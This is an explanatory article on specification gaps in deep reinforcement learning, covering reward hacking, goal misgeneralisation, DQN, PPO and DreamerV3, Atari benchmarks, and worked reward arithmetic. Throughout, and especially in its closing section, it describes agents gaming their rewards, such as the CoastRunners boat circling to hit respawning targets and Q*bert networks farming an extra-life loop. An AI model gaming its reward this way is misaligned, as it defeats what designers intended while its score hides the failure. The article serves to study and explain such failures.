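# Specification gaps and unintended behaviour in deep reinforcement learning agents trained from raw observations

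## What counts as a gap between the task intended and the behaviour learned?

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring a high numerical reward. Deep reinforcement learning computes those actions with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Researchers have trained such agents to play video games and control robots from raw observations, such as the pixels of a game screen or a robot's camera. The designers have a task in mind, but the agent receives only images and numbers. It can therefore earn a high reward while doing something its designers never wanted, or behave well during training and badly afterwards. A specification gap is any difference between the intended task and the learned behaviour that a high reward in training does not reveal.

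### The parts of the problem

At each step, an agent receives an observation and takes an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, which is a single number. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising machine learning systems, gives the example of a household robot that earns positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and a negative one for breaking it. Researchers call the full situation the "state". An observation may show only part of it, as when an image leaves out whatever lies beyond its edge.

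One run from start to finish, such as a single game, is an episode. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives after a hundred steps counts for a little over a third of its undiscounted value, so a policy that reaches the same reward sooner has a higher return.

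Many training environments generate their own layouts, called levels, and one game can supply thousands of different mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the reward function $R$, and $V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$ for the average expected return over levels drawn from a distribution $\Lambda$. Ordinary training looks for a policy with a high average on the training distribution. The agent later meets levels from a test distribution (or deployment distribution), which may be quite different, and a situation unlike those sampled in training is called out of distribution. Because the notation separates the reward function from the environment, it can be used to compare how the same policy scores under two different goals.

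### Task, reward and behaviour

The intended task, the written reward and the acquired behaviour are easy to confuse. The intended task is what the designers want done, and usually nobody has written it down in full. The written reward is the function that scores the agent during training, either code that a programmer wrote or a second network that learned to score behaviour. The acquired behaviour is what the policy does, in training and elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar division, taken from an earlier DeepMind article. It distinguishes the ideal objective ("wishes"), the design objective ("blueprint") and the revealed objective, which is the one that best describes what the system in fact does.

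A gap can arise at either link in this chain. The textbook-like survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the gap between what designers want and the reward they implement with a drone that is rewarded for covering users on the ground. The drone raises its score by hovering close to them, but its battery drains to a dangerous level. The survey recommends logging measures of the real task separately from the training reward, since the policy optimises only the implemented reward.

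The gap between blueprint and behaviour is less familiar because it can occur even when the reward is right. For example, an agent might start in the middle of a corridor of cells with a coin at the right-hand end. The corridor's length varies from level to level, but the coin is always at that end. The agent earns 1 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. The designers want the agent to collect the coin, and that is exactly what it is rewarded for.

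On levels of this kind, a policy that locates the coin in the image and walks to it takes the same actions and receives the same images as a policy that simply walks right. If the coin is $k$ steps away, both earn $\gamma^{k-1}$, so the reward cannot distinguish "reach the coin" from "go right", however many such levels are used in training. According to Shah and colleagues, which policy emerges depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others, and on random effects such as the starting values of the network's adjustable numbers.

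The difference becomes visible once somebody puts the coin at the left end. The coin-seeking policy still earns $\gamma^{k-1}$ and the right-going policy earns nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a precise definition of such a level. Let $R$ be the true goal and $\tilde{R}$ a proxy goal, here "reach the right-hand end". A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one:

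$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than a chosen margin $C$. The definition is deliberately one-sided, because what matters is whether training on the level penalises pursuit of the proxy. Moving the coin in the corridor is not enough to make a level distinguishing, because any agent that walks right will still collect a coin halfway between the start and the right-hand end.

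The tie can also be approximate. If one training level in a thousand has its coin on the left, the policy that goes right loses at most a thousandth of a point of average return, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum may not remove the fault.

### Sorting the failures

The same corridor, slightly altered, yields each of the main kinds of failure. Suppose first that the designers want the agent to walk to the coin and stop there, but they write a reward of 1 for every entry into the coin's cell and forget to end the episode. An agent that arrives and stands still earns $\gamma^{k-1}$. An agent that steps off the cell and back on again, for ever, earns

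$$\gamma^{k-1}(1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots) = \frac{\gamma^{k-1}}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about fifty times as much. This is reward hacking: high written reward together with failure at the intended task. The pacing appears in training, with no unfamiliar situation to provoke it, as it did with the well-known boat-racing agent that circled to hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the course.

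If a policy trained with the corrected reward still walks right and misses a coin on the left, it shows goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing a wrong goal in new situations despite a correct training reward. In CoinRun, a platform video game, trained agents ran past coins that experimenters had moved away from the end of the level.

Capability failure is simpler. If all the training corridors have the same length, the agent may only memorise a sequence, such as five steps to the right, and learn nothing in particular to do after that. In a longer corridor, it falls short of the coin and then moves aimlessly. This is a capability failure because the agent has no goal after the fifth step, rather than a wrong one.

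Finally, suppose the right-hand wall is red in every training image and the policy steers by the colour. The red wall is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what makes the action right. The type of failure depends on how the cue changes. If the left wall is now red and the right wall grey, the agent walks directly to the wrong end, which is goal misgeneralisation. If both walls are grey, it may wander, which is capability failure.

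| Failure | Written reward in training | Written reward in new situations | Competence in new situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High | Usually still high | Kept |
| Goal misgeneralisation | High | Low | Kept |
| Capability failure | High | Low | Lost |
| Reliance on a shortcut | High | Low once cue and task come apart | Kept or lost |

The last row overlaps with the two above it because "shortcut" names a cause, while the other labels name outcomes. The first column is the same in every row, so in practice somebody who watches only the training score cannot tell these agents from one another or from an agent that has learned the task.

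The table's column for new situations follows *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which distinguishes the two competent failures by how the unintended behaviour scores on the reward function. It scores well under a misspecified reward and badly under goal misgeneralisation. The same behaviour can be either failure, depending on the reward. Suppose the designers of the corridor had noticed that the coin is always on the right and had written a reward for reaching the right-hand end. Training could then produce the same right-going policy, which would still walk away from a coin on the left, but the policy would score full marks and the fault would lie in the reward. The designers would then need to rewrite the reward, whereas to fix goal misgeneralisation they would need to change the training levels.

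Competence should have its own column because it affects how much harm an agent can do. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that has lost its abilities can cause only accidents through incompetence, whereas a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

### Names for gaming the reward

The vocabulary is newer than the problem, and authors use it inconsistently. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, apply that term to behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without bringing about the intended outcome, and they had collected around 60 examples. Most later authors treat "reward hacking" as a synonym. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first equates the two terms but then lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking, alongside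 others such as direct interference with the reward mechanism. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, note that some writers reserve "reward hacking" for exploits that arise during training, while others extend it to any exploitation of an evaluation, even after training.

"Reward misspecification" is best kept for faults in the reward function, and "reward hacking" for what an agent does with them. A reward can be wrong for years without harm if no agent is good enough to find the exploit. Krakovna and colleagues similarly note that a weaker algorithm may stay closer to the intended solution than a stronger one. The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues (2022) also concerns what a reward permits. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) summarises it, a proxy reward is hackable if some policy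 scores strictly higher than another under the proxy but strictly lower under the true reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) credits that work with separating reward hacking from reward misspecification more broadly.

Researchers disagree about how much belongs to the "specification". Krakovna and colleagues (2020) include the choice of training environment. Under that definition, the corridor whose coin never moves is a faulty specification, and the right-going policy might count as specification gaming. Shah and colleagues (2022), four of whom also wrote the 2020 article, use a narrower definition. They say specification gaming requires incorrect feedback, while goal misgeneralisation arises from feedback that is correct but underspecified, so that several goals fit it equally well. The narrower definition seems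 more useful because it separates two faults with different remedies.

Even a clear exploit can be welcome. A game-playing agent that finds a loophole, for example, has shown that its learning algorithm works. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to distinguish desirable novel solutions from undesirable ones. Whether a result counts as gaming depends on what the designers wanted.

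### Names for the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation had several earlier names. In 2018, Leike and colleagues described a "reward-result gap" between what a model was optimised for and what it appears to optimise. That year, Christiano distinguished benign generalisation failures, in which the agent stops behaving capably, from malign ones, in which it capably pursues an unintended objective. Hubinger used "objective robustness failure" in 2020, and Langosco and colleagues used the same term in an early version of their paper. They then adopted "goal misgeneralisation", which Rohin Shah had proposed, partly to avoid confusion with reward misspecification.

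Their definition has two conditions: the reward at test is low, and the policy still behaves as if directed at a goal. To make the latter precise they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of one run. On the "agent" explanation the run comes from something that optimises one of many possible reward functions $R$; on the "device" explanation it comes from a fixed rule $d$ with no goal. Each explanation receives a probability averaged over its candidates, weighted by how plausible each candidate was beforehand:

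$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The policy counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its test runs. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful prior weights over goals are hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. For their video-game agents, they instead propose a plausible goal and check whether the agents' behaviour fits it.

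Shah and colleagues also require the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could learn to perform the task well with little further tuning compared with learning it from scratch. Suppose the coin is behind a locked door on the left, and an agent that has never learned anything about doors walks purposefully to the right-hand end and earns nothing. This is goal misgeneralisation under the earlier definition but a capability failure under the stricter one, because the agent could not have fetched the coin whatever its goal. Both definitions concern only behaviour, and Shah and colleagues state that the model need not represent a goal internally or desire to pursue one.

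Neither definition specifies how low a reward must be to count as low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that Langosco and colleagues formalise goal-directedness but do not set this threshold. The threshold matters for an agent that picks up some of the coins by accident, because it is not obvious whether its score counts as low until someone chooses a baseline.

Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with systems that pursue unintended goals, often call the wrong-reward case "outer" misalignment and the wrong-generalisation case "inner" misalignment. These terms cause trouble, partly because some authors reserve "inner" for mesa-optimisation, in which the learned network itself runs a search guided by its own objective. A policy that walks right does not need to run such a search. The outer case is also hard to define, since it seems to depend on how the reward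 would have judged situations that never came up. One can check this for a hand-written reward by running the code, but there may be no way to know what human raters would have said, and in either case a reward that was never given cannot have shaped the policy. *Outer vs inner misalignment* therefore sorts failures by whether their main cause is incorrect rewards during training or the inductive biases that govern generalisation. This is more workable, though a failure that results from both a slightly wrong reward and a slightly narrow set of levels may have no single main cause.

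The last dispute is over whether learning a shortcut counts as goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues are willing to describe an image classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them as having the misgeneralised goal of detecting snow. Abdel Sadek and colleagues see a similarity, but they use "goal misgeneralisation" for shortcut reward functions and say that work on shortcut learning concerns shortcut policies. Langosco and colleagues think goals and capabilities are hard to separate in classification but easier to separate in reinforcement learning, where capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works and the goal to understanding what earns reward. For an agent that acts on pixels, the wording matters less than the accompanying test, which is to change the cue while keeping the task the same and see whether the agent competently pursues a different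 goal or stops acting competently.

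## How does an agent learn a task from images and a score?

The coin-seeking and right-going policies in the corridor earned identical returns, and those returns were the learning algorithm's only evidence of which policy the designers wanted. Real agents learn from the same kind of evidence. Plaat recalls in *Learning to Play* (2026) that until 2013 games researchers widely regarded neural networks as too slow and inaccurate to be useful. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console.

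In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues used the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs Atari 2600 games and lets a program play them. Their agent received the screen image, the change in the game's score, a signal when the game ended, and a set of numbered actions. It had no access to the emulator's internal state. Two years later, their paper *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* extended the method to 49 games and also gave the agent the number of lives left.

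### From the screen to an action

An Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels in 128 colours, and the console draws sixty frames a second. The 2015 agent first merged each frame with the previous one by taking the higher value at every pixel, because the console draws some objects only in alternate frames. It then kept only the brightness of each pixel and shrank the frame to 84 × 84.

A single image of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction, so the agent took the four most recent processed frames as one input of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers.

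The input then passes through convolutional layers, which slide small filters, or grids of adjustable numbers, across the image so that the same filter responds to a pattern wherever it appears. The 2015 network had three of these layers, the first with 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, the second with 64 of 4 × 4 and the third with 64 of 3 × 3. A layer of 512 units combined their results and fed an output layer with one output for each legal action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game.

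Each output of the network estimates an action value, written $Q(s,a)$, which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. The network has one output per action, so a single pass estimates every value, and the agent picks the action with the highest. The outputs are only numbered, so the agent must learn from experience what each action does, whereas a person with a joystick can guess that pushing it up will move something up.

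### One update in numbers

Training relies on a consistency condition called the Bellman equation. If the action values are right, the value of an action equals the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation $s'$. The algorithm uses the right-hand side of that equation as a target $y$ and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{loss} = \big(y - Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

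Suppose an action earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the network's highest value in the next situation is 5.0. The target is $1 + 0.99 \times 5.0 = 5.95$. If the network valued the action at 5.5, the error is 0.45 and the loss is about 0.20. The algorithm then changes the network's numbers slightly to raise the estimate.

In a table with a separate entry for each situation, a step size of one tenth would move the entry from 5.5 to 5.545 and leave the others unchanged. A network has no separate entries, so the same adjustment also shifts its estimates for other images that activate the same filters. This lets the agent play on screens it hasn't seen before, but it also means that an irrelevant feature of the image can affect the agent's choices if it usually appears just before a reward.

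Only 1 of the 5.95 in the target came from the game. The other 4.95 was the network's own estimate, which earlier rewards had shaped in the same way. If the game had ended on that step, there would be no next situation to estimate, so the target would be 1 and the error −4.5.

The update uses the images before and after the action, the action itself, the reward, and whether the episode ended. The algorithm receives no description of the task and no reason for any reward. If a missile hits an enemy at the moment a light flashes, the agent receives a reward of 1 with no indication of which event earned it. The agent can tell them apart only through later experience in which one happens without the other. Mnih and colleagues wrote in 2013 that their network learned from the same inputs as a human player. The network did receive the same screen and score, but a human player already knows what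 missiles and enemies are, and usually what the player is supposed to do with them.

### Keeping the learning stable

Earlier work had shown that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning its estimates could grow without limit. DQN's main protection is experience replay. The agent stores its most recent million frames of experience and trains on batches of 32 moments drawn at random. Each experience can then be used in many updates, and a batch no longer consists of nearly identical consecutive frames. Replay also weakens a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues describe. If the best action is currently to move left, the new data come mostly from the left side of the screen, and if the best action then changes to moving right, they come mostly from the right side.

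In the 2015 version, Mnih and colleagues began computing targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, which they refreshed only at intervals. The target includes the network's own estimate of the next situation's value, so without the older copy, an update that raises the value of one situation often raises the value of the next and moves the target upwards. They also limited the error in each update to between −1 and 1, so the −4.5 above would have counted as −1. Performance fell when they disabled replay or the target network.

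An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one. DQN therefore chose a random action with a probability that fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed at 0.1.

This recipe is still in use. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the 2015 filter sizes, a memory of a million experiences and batches of 32, and copies its target network every 10,000 decisions. But its network predicts a distribution over 51 possible returns instead of the single number that DQN predicted.

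### Actors, critics and PPO

DQN has no separate policy and just picks the action with the largest output. This is hard to do for a robot whose joints can move by any amount, because there is no short list of actions to compare. Policy-gradient methods train a network to output the probabilities of actions directly, and raise the probability of actions that turned out well. Most experiments on goal misgeneralisation use one of these methods, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*.

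PPO usually has two parts, which may share layers. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts the return $V(s)$ from the present situation. The difference between what happened and what the critic predicted gives an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action was than the actor's usual behaviour. Over a single step the estimate is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

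With a reward of 1 and critic values of 5.5 for the current state and 5.0 for the next, $\delta_t$ is again 0.45. DQN would use this number to correct a value, while PPO uses it both for that and to make the action more likely. In practice, PPO sums these differences over several steps, giving later ones less weight.

A batch of experience describes the policy that collected it. If training takes many steps on one batch, the policy can move so far that the batch no longer says anything useful about it, and performance may collapse. PPO removes the incentive to move far. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of the action divided by the old one, and $\hat{A}_t$ the estimated advantage. The algorithm maximises the average of

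$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where "clip" holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2.

Suppose the old policy took an action with probability 0.5 and the action's advantage was 0.45. Raising the probability improves the objective until the probability reaches 0.6, where the ratio is 1.2. If the advantage was −0.45 instead, lowering the probability stops helping at 0.4. Taking the minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If the probability of the bad action has risen to 0.7, the ratio is 1.4 and the two terms are −0.63 and −0.54. The minimum is −0.63, which still changes with the probability, so training lowers the probability again.

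The full algorithm runs several copies of the environment at once and collects a fixed number of steps from each. It updates the policy by making several passes over this data, then repeats the process with the new policy. The objective usually includes a term that favours varied actions, which takes the place of DQN's random moves.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks in which the agent received numerical measurements, not images. They scaled the scores so that a random policy earned 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Without clipping or any other restraint, it averaged −0.39, largely because it did far worse than random on one task. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the best average score over all of training in 30, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, did best in 28 when only the last hundred episodes counted. PPO is probably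 popular at least as much for its simplicity as for its final scores.

### Practising inside a learned model

DQN and PPO both learn from actual play and can need enormous amounts of it. An agent can instead learn a model that predicts what the environment will do, then practise inside that model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues introduced the best-known agent of this kind, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and published the work in *Nature* in 2025.

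DreamerV3 first compresses each image into a compact code. From the codes and actions so far, its world model predicts the next code, the next reward and whether the episode will continue. A decoder also rebuilds the image from the code, which forces the code to retain what was on the screen. The actor and critic then train on imagined sequences. Starting from a remembered moment, the actor picks an action, the model predicts the result, and this repeats over a horizon of 16 steps, after which the critic's estimate stands in for all later rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the training target as

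$$V_t^{\lambda} = \hat{r}_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)V(z_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}^{\lambda}\big),$$

where $\hat{r}_t$ is a predicted reward and $z_{t+1}$ the next imagined code. At $\lambda = 0$ this reduces to the one-step target of the worked example, and larger values give more weight to imagined rewards further ahead. When DreamerV3 plays for real, the actor chooses directly, with no planning.

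Reward shapes how this agent represents the screen less than it does in DQN. Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals from shaping the world model's codes and found that performance depended mainly on the image-reconstruction signal, and much less on rewards and values. But a code that records both the coin and the wall doesn't determine which of them the agent should walk to. The actor still learns that from predicted reward, so an error in the reward predictor can mislead it even when the game's own reward is correct.

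The most publicised result came from Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools in a randomly generated world. Getting a diamond requires a chain of twelve items and takes experienced players about twenty minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained found diamonds within 100 million steps. Each learned without human examples, using one graphics processor for nine days. An earlier agent, VPT, learned from recordings of human players and used 720 graphics processors, also for nine days.

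*TransDreamerV3* (2025) says DreamerV3 solves the diamond task only occasionally. The two accounts may be compatible, since an agent can find diamonds at some point in training and still miss them in most episodes.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a successor, Dreamer 4, which was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recorded play. Its world model runs in real time on one graphics processor, but it has a short memory. It also predicts the player's inventory imprecisely, which matters because the task consists of collecting items.

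### What "general" has meant

Researchers adopted Atari games to measure general competence. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) explains that the Arcade Learning Environment uses these games because they are varied, each is interesting enough to resemble problems that might arise in practice, and outsiders designed them, so researchers could not tailor them to their own methods.

In 2013, "general" referred to the algorithm, which used the same network design and settings for every game but trained a separate network from scratch for each. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reports average scores above those of a human expert on Breakout (168 against 31), Enduro and Pong. On Seaquest, the agent scored 1,705 and the human 28,010. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues reported an agent that reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. In Breakout,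 it dug a tunnel at the side of the wall and sent the ball behind it to destroy bricks from above, a long-term strategy that nobody had programmed. The agent still failed at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires planning over much longer periods.

The usual yardstick has been the human-normalised score,

$$\frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}},$$

which is 0% for random play and 100% for the tester. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, so 100% is a long way from perfect play. The human figure also varies with its source: the 2013 expert scored −3 at Pong, whereas the reference list in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives 14.6.

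Averages of this score could hide complete failures. By 2020 several agents had average scores of several thousand per cent and still learned nothing on a few games. Agent57 was the first to pass the human reference on all 57 games of the standard set. Badia and colleagues also reported a capped average, in which no game counts for more than 100%:

| Agent | Games above the human reference | Average score | Capped average |
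|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 51 | 5,662% | 89.9% |
| R2D2 (bandit) | 54 | 5,462% | 96.9% |
| Agent57 | 57 | 4,766% | 100% |

MuZero has the highest average score of the three agents but also the worst failures. Agent57 needed 5 billion frames to pass the reference score on its first 51 games and 78 billion to pass it on the last, Skiing. At sixty frames a second, that is about 41 years of play.

A high score on a fixed game also doesn't show what the agent has learned. Mnih and colleagues report that, before DQN, another group had evolved networks that found deterministic sequences of moves exploiting design flaws in several Atari games. Researchers now commonly use "sticky actions", which make the emulator repeat the previous action at random moments, so that a memorised sequence fails. But the game itself stays the same, and scores often fall when it is altered slightly.

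Procgen consists of 16 games, including CoinRun, that generate their levels at random and add visual distractions, so an agent must handle layouts it has never seen. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3, using the same settings as for Atari and Minecraft, matched a specially tuned algorithm on Procgen within 50 million frames. But new levels come from the same generator as the old ones, so they share any fixed pattern in it, such as the corridor's coin that never moved.

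Agents passed the human reference on Atari years ago, and much of the work in 2026 concerns how much experience and computation they need. MEME, the agent from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), scored about 7,400 on the maze game Amidar after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had scored 330 after a billion. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) raised this to 14,387 at 200 million frames, compared with 3,612 for DreamerV3, 1,269 for the original DQN and 1,720 for the human reference. Agent57 eventually reached about 28,700, but that took 90 billion frames, and its developers used a more lenient measure, reporting its best score during training rather than its last.

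Results are much weaker under tighter limits. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) studies agents that learn from each experience as it arrives. After 40 million frames, the best variant reached more than six times the human reference score on Kangaroo but 15% of that score on Alien, where DQN reached 8%.

A single network for every game has also proved harder to achieve than a single algorithm. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests JAT, one network trained on many tasks, on all 57 games. JAT scored nearly eight times the human reference on Boxing, 17% of it on Alien and 1% on Asteroids. The paper's method for adjusting the agent during play raised Alien to 26% and left Asteroids at 1%. The benchmark is also still being developed. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds the Arcade Learning Environment to run faster and make the games easier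 to modify.

### Choices that change the task

Researchers adjust the reward and the environment so that these agents can learn at all. Several of these seemingly minor technical adjustments change which behaviour is best, and the final score may not reveal this.

DQN's developers replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, because scores vary greatly in size between games and they used the same learning rate for all of them. Suppose a game offers small targets worth 10 points and a large one worth 200. After this clipping, each target gives a reward of 1, so hitting two small targets earns more than hitting the large one. The clipped reward is thus a proxy for the score, and *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that clipping could hurt performance because the agent cannot tell large rewards from small ones. The developers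 trained the agent on the clipped reward but evaluated it on the original score.

DreamerV3 avoids this with the function $\text{sign}(x)\ln(|x|+1)$, which compresses large numbers without making them equal. Rewards of 10 and 200 become about 2.4 and 5.3, and the agent reverses the compression when it reads out a prediction.

Discounting also changes the task. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 now is worth more than a reward of 2 a hundred steps later, although a player who wants the highest score should wait. With one decision every four frames, a thousand decisions take a little over a minute, and a reward that far away is discounted to about 1/23,000 of its original value.

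In Skiing, the only reward comes at the end of the run and depends on the time taken, with five seconds added for each missed gate. For an agent with a short horizon, steering through the first gate therefore adds almost nothing to the discounted reward. Badia and colleagues found that an earlier agent, R2D2, exceeded the human reference score on Skiing once they raised its discount factor to 0.9999, which preserves about 90% of the value of a reward a thousand steps away. Using that setting for every game made learning unstable, so their own agent, Agent57, selects a discount factor for each game as it learns.

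Frame skipping affects what the agent can perceive. DQN chose an action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between, which let it play about four times as many games for the same computation. In Space Invaders the lasers blink, and at this interval the agent received only frames in which they were invisible. The developers therefore used every third frame for that game. With every fourth frame, the agent could not have learned to dodge the lasers, and changing the reward would not have helped.

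In games with a life counter, the 2015 agent's training treated losing a life as the end of the episode. In the worked update, losing a life on that step would cut the target from 5.95 to 1, even if the player had two lives left. An agent trained this way behaves as though rewards after losing a life are worth nothing. It will probably be more careful than the score requires, and it has no reason to sacrifice a life even when that would raise the total score.

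Minecraft also needed a change of this kind. An agent that picks its actions partly at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break a block, so Hafner and colleagues followed earlier work and changed how blocks break. Their agents found diamonds in a slightly easier game than the one people play.

Some agents also receive extra rewards unrelated to the score. Agent57 adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, because in games such as Montezuma's Revenge hundreds of actions may pass before the first point. It trains 32 policies that give this bonus different weights. Badia and colleagues illustrate the effect in an empty room of 15 × 15 cells with one coin, where touching the coin earns 1 and ends the episode. A policy with no bonus does best by taking the shortest path to the coin. A policy with a large bonus does best by visiting every other cell and avoiding the coin, because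 collecting it would end the exploration. Agent57 limits this problem by using the game score alone to choose which policy plays.

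## Why can maximising the written reward defeat the task?

Agent57 uses the game score to choose which policy plays, and this works only if the score measures the task. In several well-known cases of reward hacking, the written reward did not measure the task. Most of these cases involve one of three faults: a score that measures something other than the task, a bonus the agent can collect repeatedly, or a bug in the simulator.

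### A score that is not the task

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game, and most people would say its aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain that the company had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

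The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle, timing its movement to knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally. Clark and Amodei do not say whether the agent received pixels as input.

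Krakovna and colleagues classify the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for progress that makes the final objective easier to learn. But according to OpenAI, the points were the game's own score, not a bonus added to a reward for finishing. A designer can fix a faulty shaping reward by deleting it and keeping the reward for the task, but without the points for targets, the CoastRunners agent would have had little to learn from.

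The arcade game Q*bert produced a similar loop. The player hops between platforms and completes a level by changing the colour of all of them. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play it from pixels, with the same 84 × 84 × 4 input as DQN and nearly the same network, but used an evolution strategy instead of reinforcement learning. The program made 798 copies of the current network, added random noise to the 1.7 million adjustable numbers in each, and ran each copy for one episode. It then ranked the copies by score, moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50, and repeated the process. The method uses no action values or discounting, so only an episode's total score counts.

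One of the resulting networks collected some points at the start and then made no further attempt to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating the cycle.

This was possible because Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not end a training episode when the player lost a life. They wanted to allow strategies that span several lives. The 2015 version of DQN treated a lost life as the end of the episode during training, so it would have had no incentive to jump.

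The evolved networks also learned from unclipped scores, and in some games they favoured large rewards, sometimes at the expense of the main objective. In Alien, the best network picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appear to collect the reward for eliminating each new one. It could not detect when the invincibility ended.

### What a loop is worth

Whether circling is better than finishing depends on the points, the distances and the discount factor. Suppose an agent can earn one point every 10 steps for ever, or finish the course after 200 steps, which ends the episode. At $\gamma = 0.99$, circling is worth

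$$0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20} + 0.99^{30} + \dots = \frac{0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx 9.5.$$

A bonus of $B$ points for finishing arrives after 200 steps, so at the start it is worth $0.99^{200}B$, or about $0.134B$. Ignoring any points collected on the way, the agent does better to finish only if

$$B > \frac{9.46}{0.134} \approx 71.$$

A designer who thought 50 points a generous prize for finishing would get an agent that circles.

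Points along the route can greatly reduce the bonus needed to make finishing worthwhile. If the route yields one point every 10 steps, as circling does, the agent loses nothing until it reaches the finish, where a bonus of about 9.5 makes up for the points it would have earned by continuing to circle. The rewards in CoastRunners were not balanced this way, because the agent could earn more in the lagoon than on the entire course.

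Adjusting the discount factor does not reliably help. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the finish loses less of its value, but the loop is worth about 99 points and the necessary bonus rises to about 121. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the loop is worth only half a point, but the agent discounts the distant finish so heavily that the bonus would have to exceed 700 million. The necessary bonus is lowest at a discount factor of about 0.995, where it is 53 points, so with a bonus of 50 points circling is the best policy at every discount factor.

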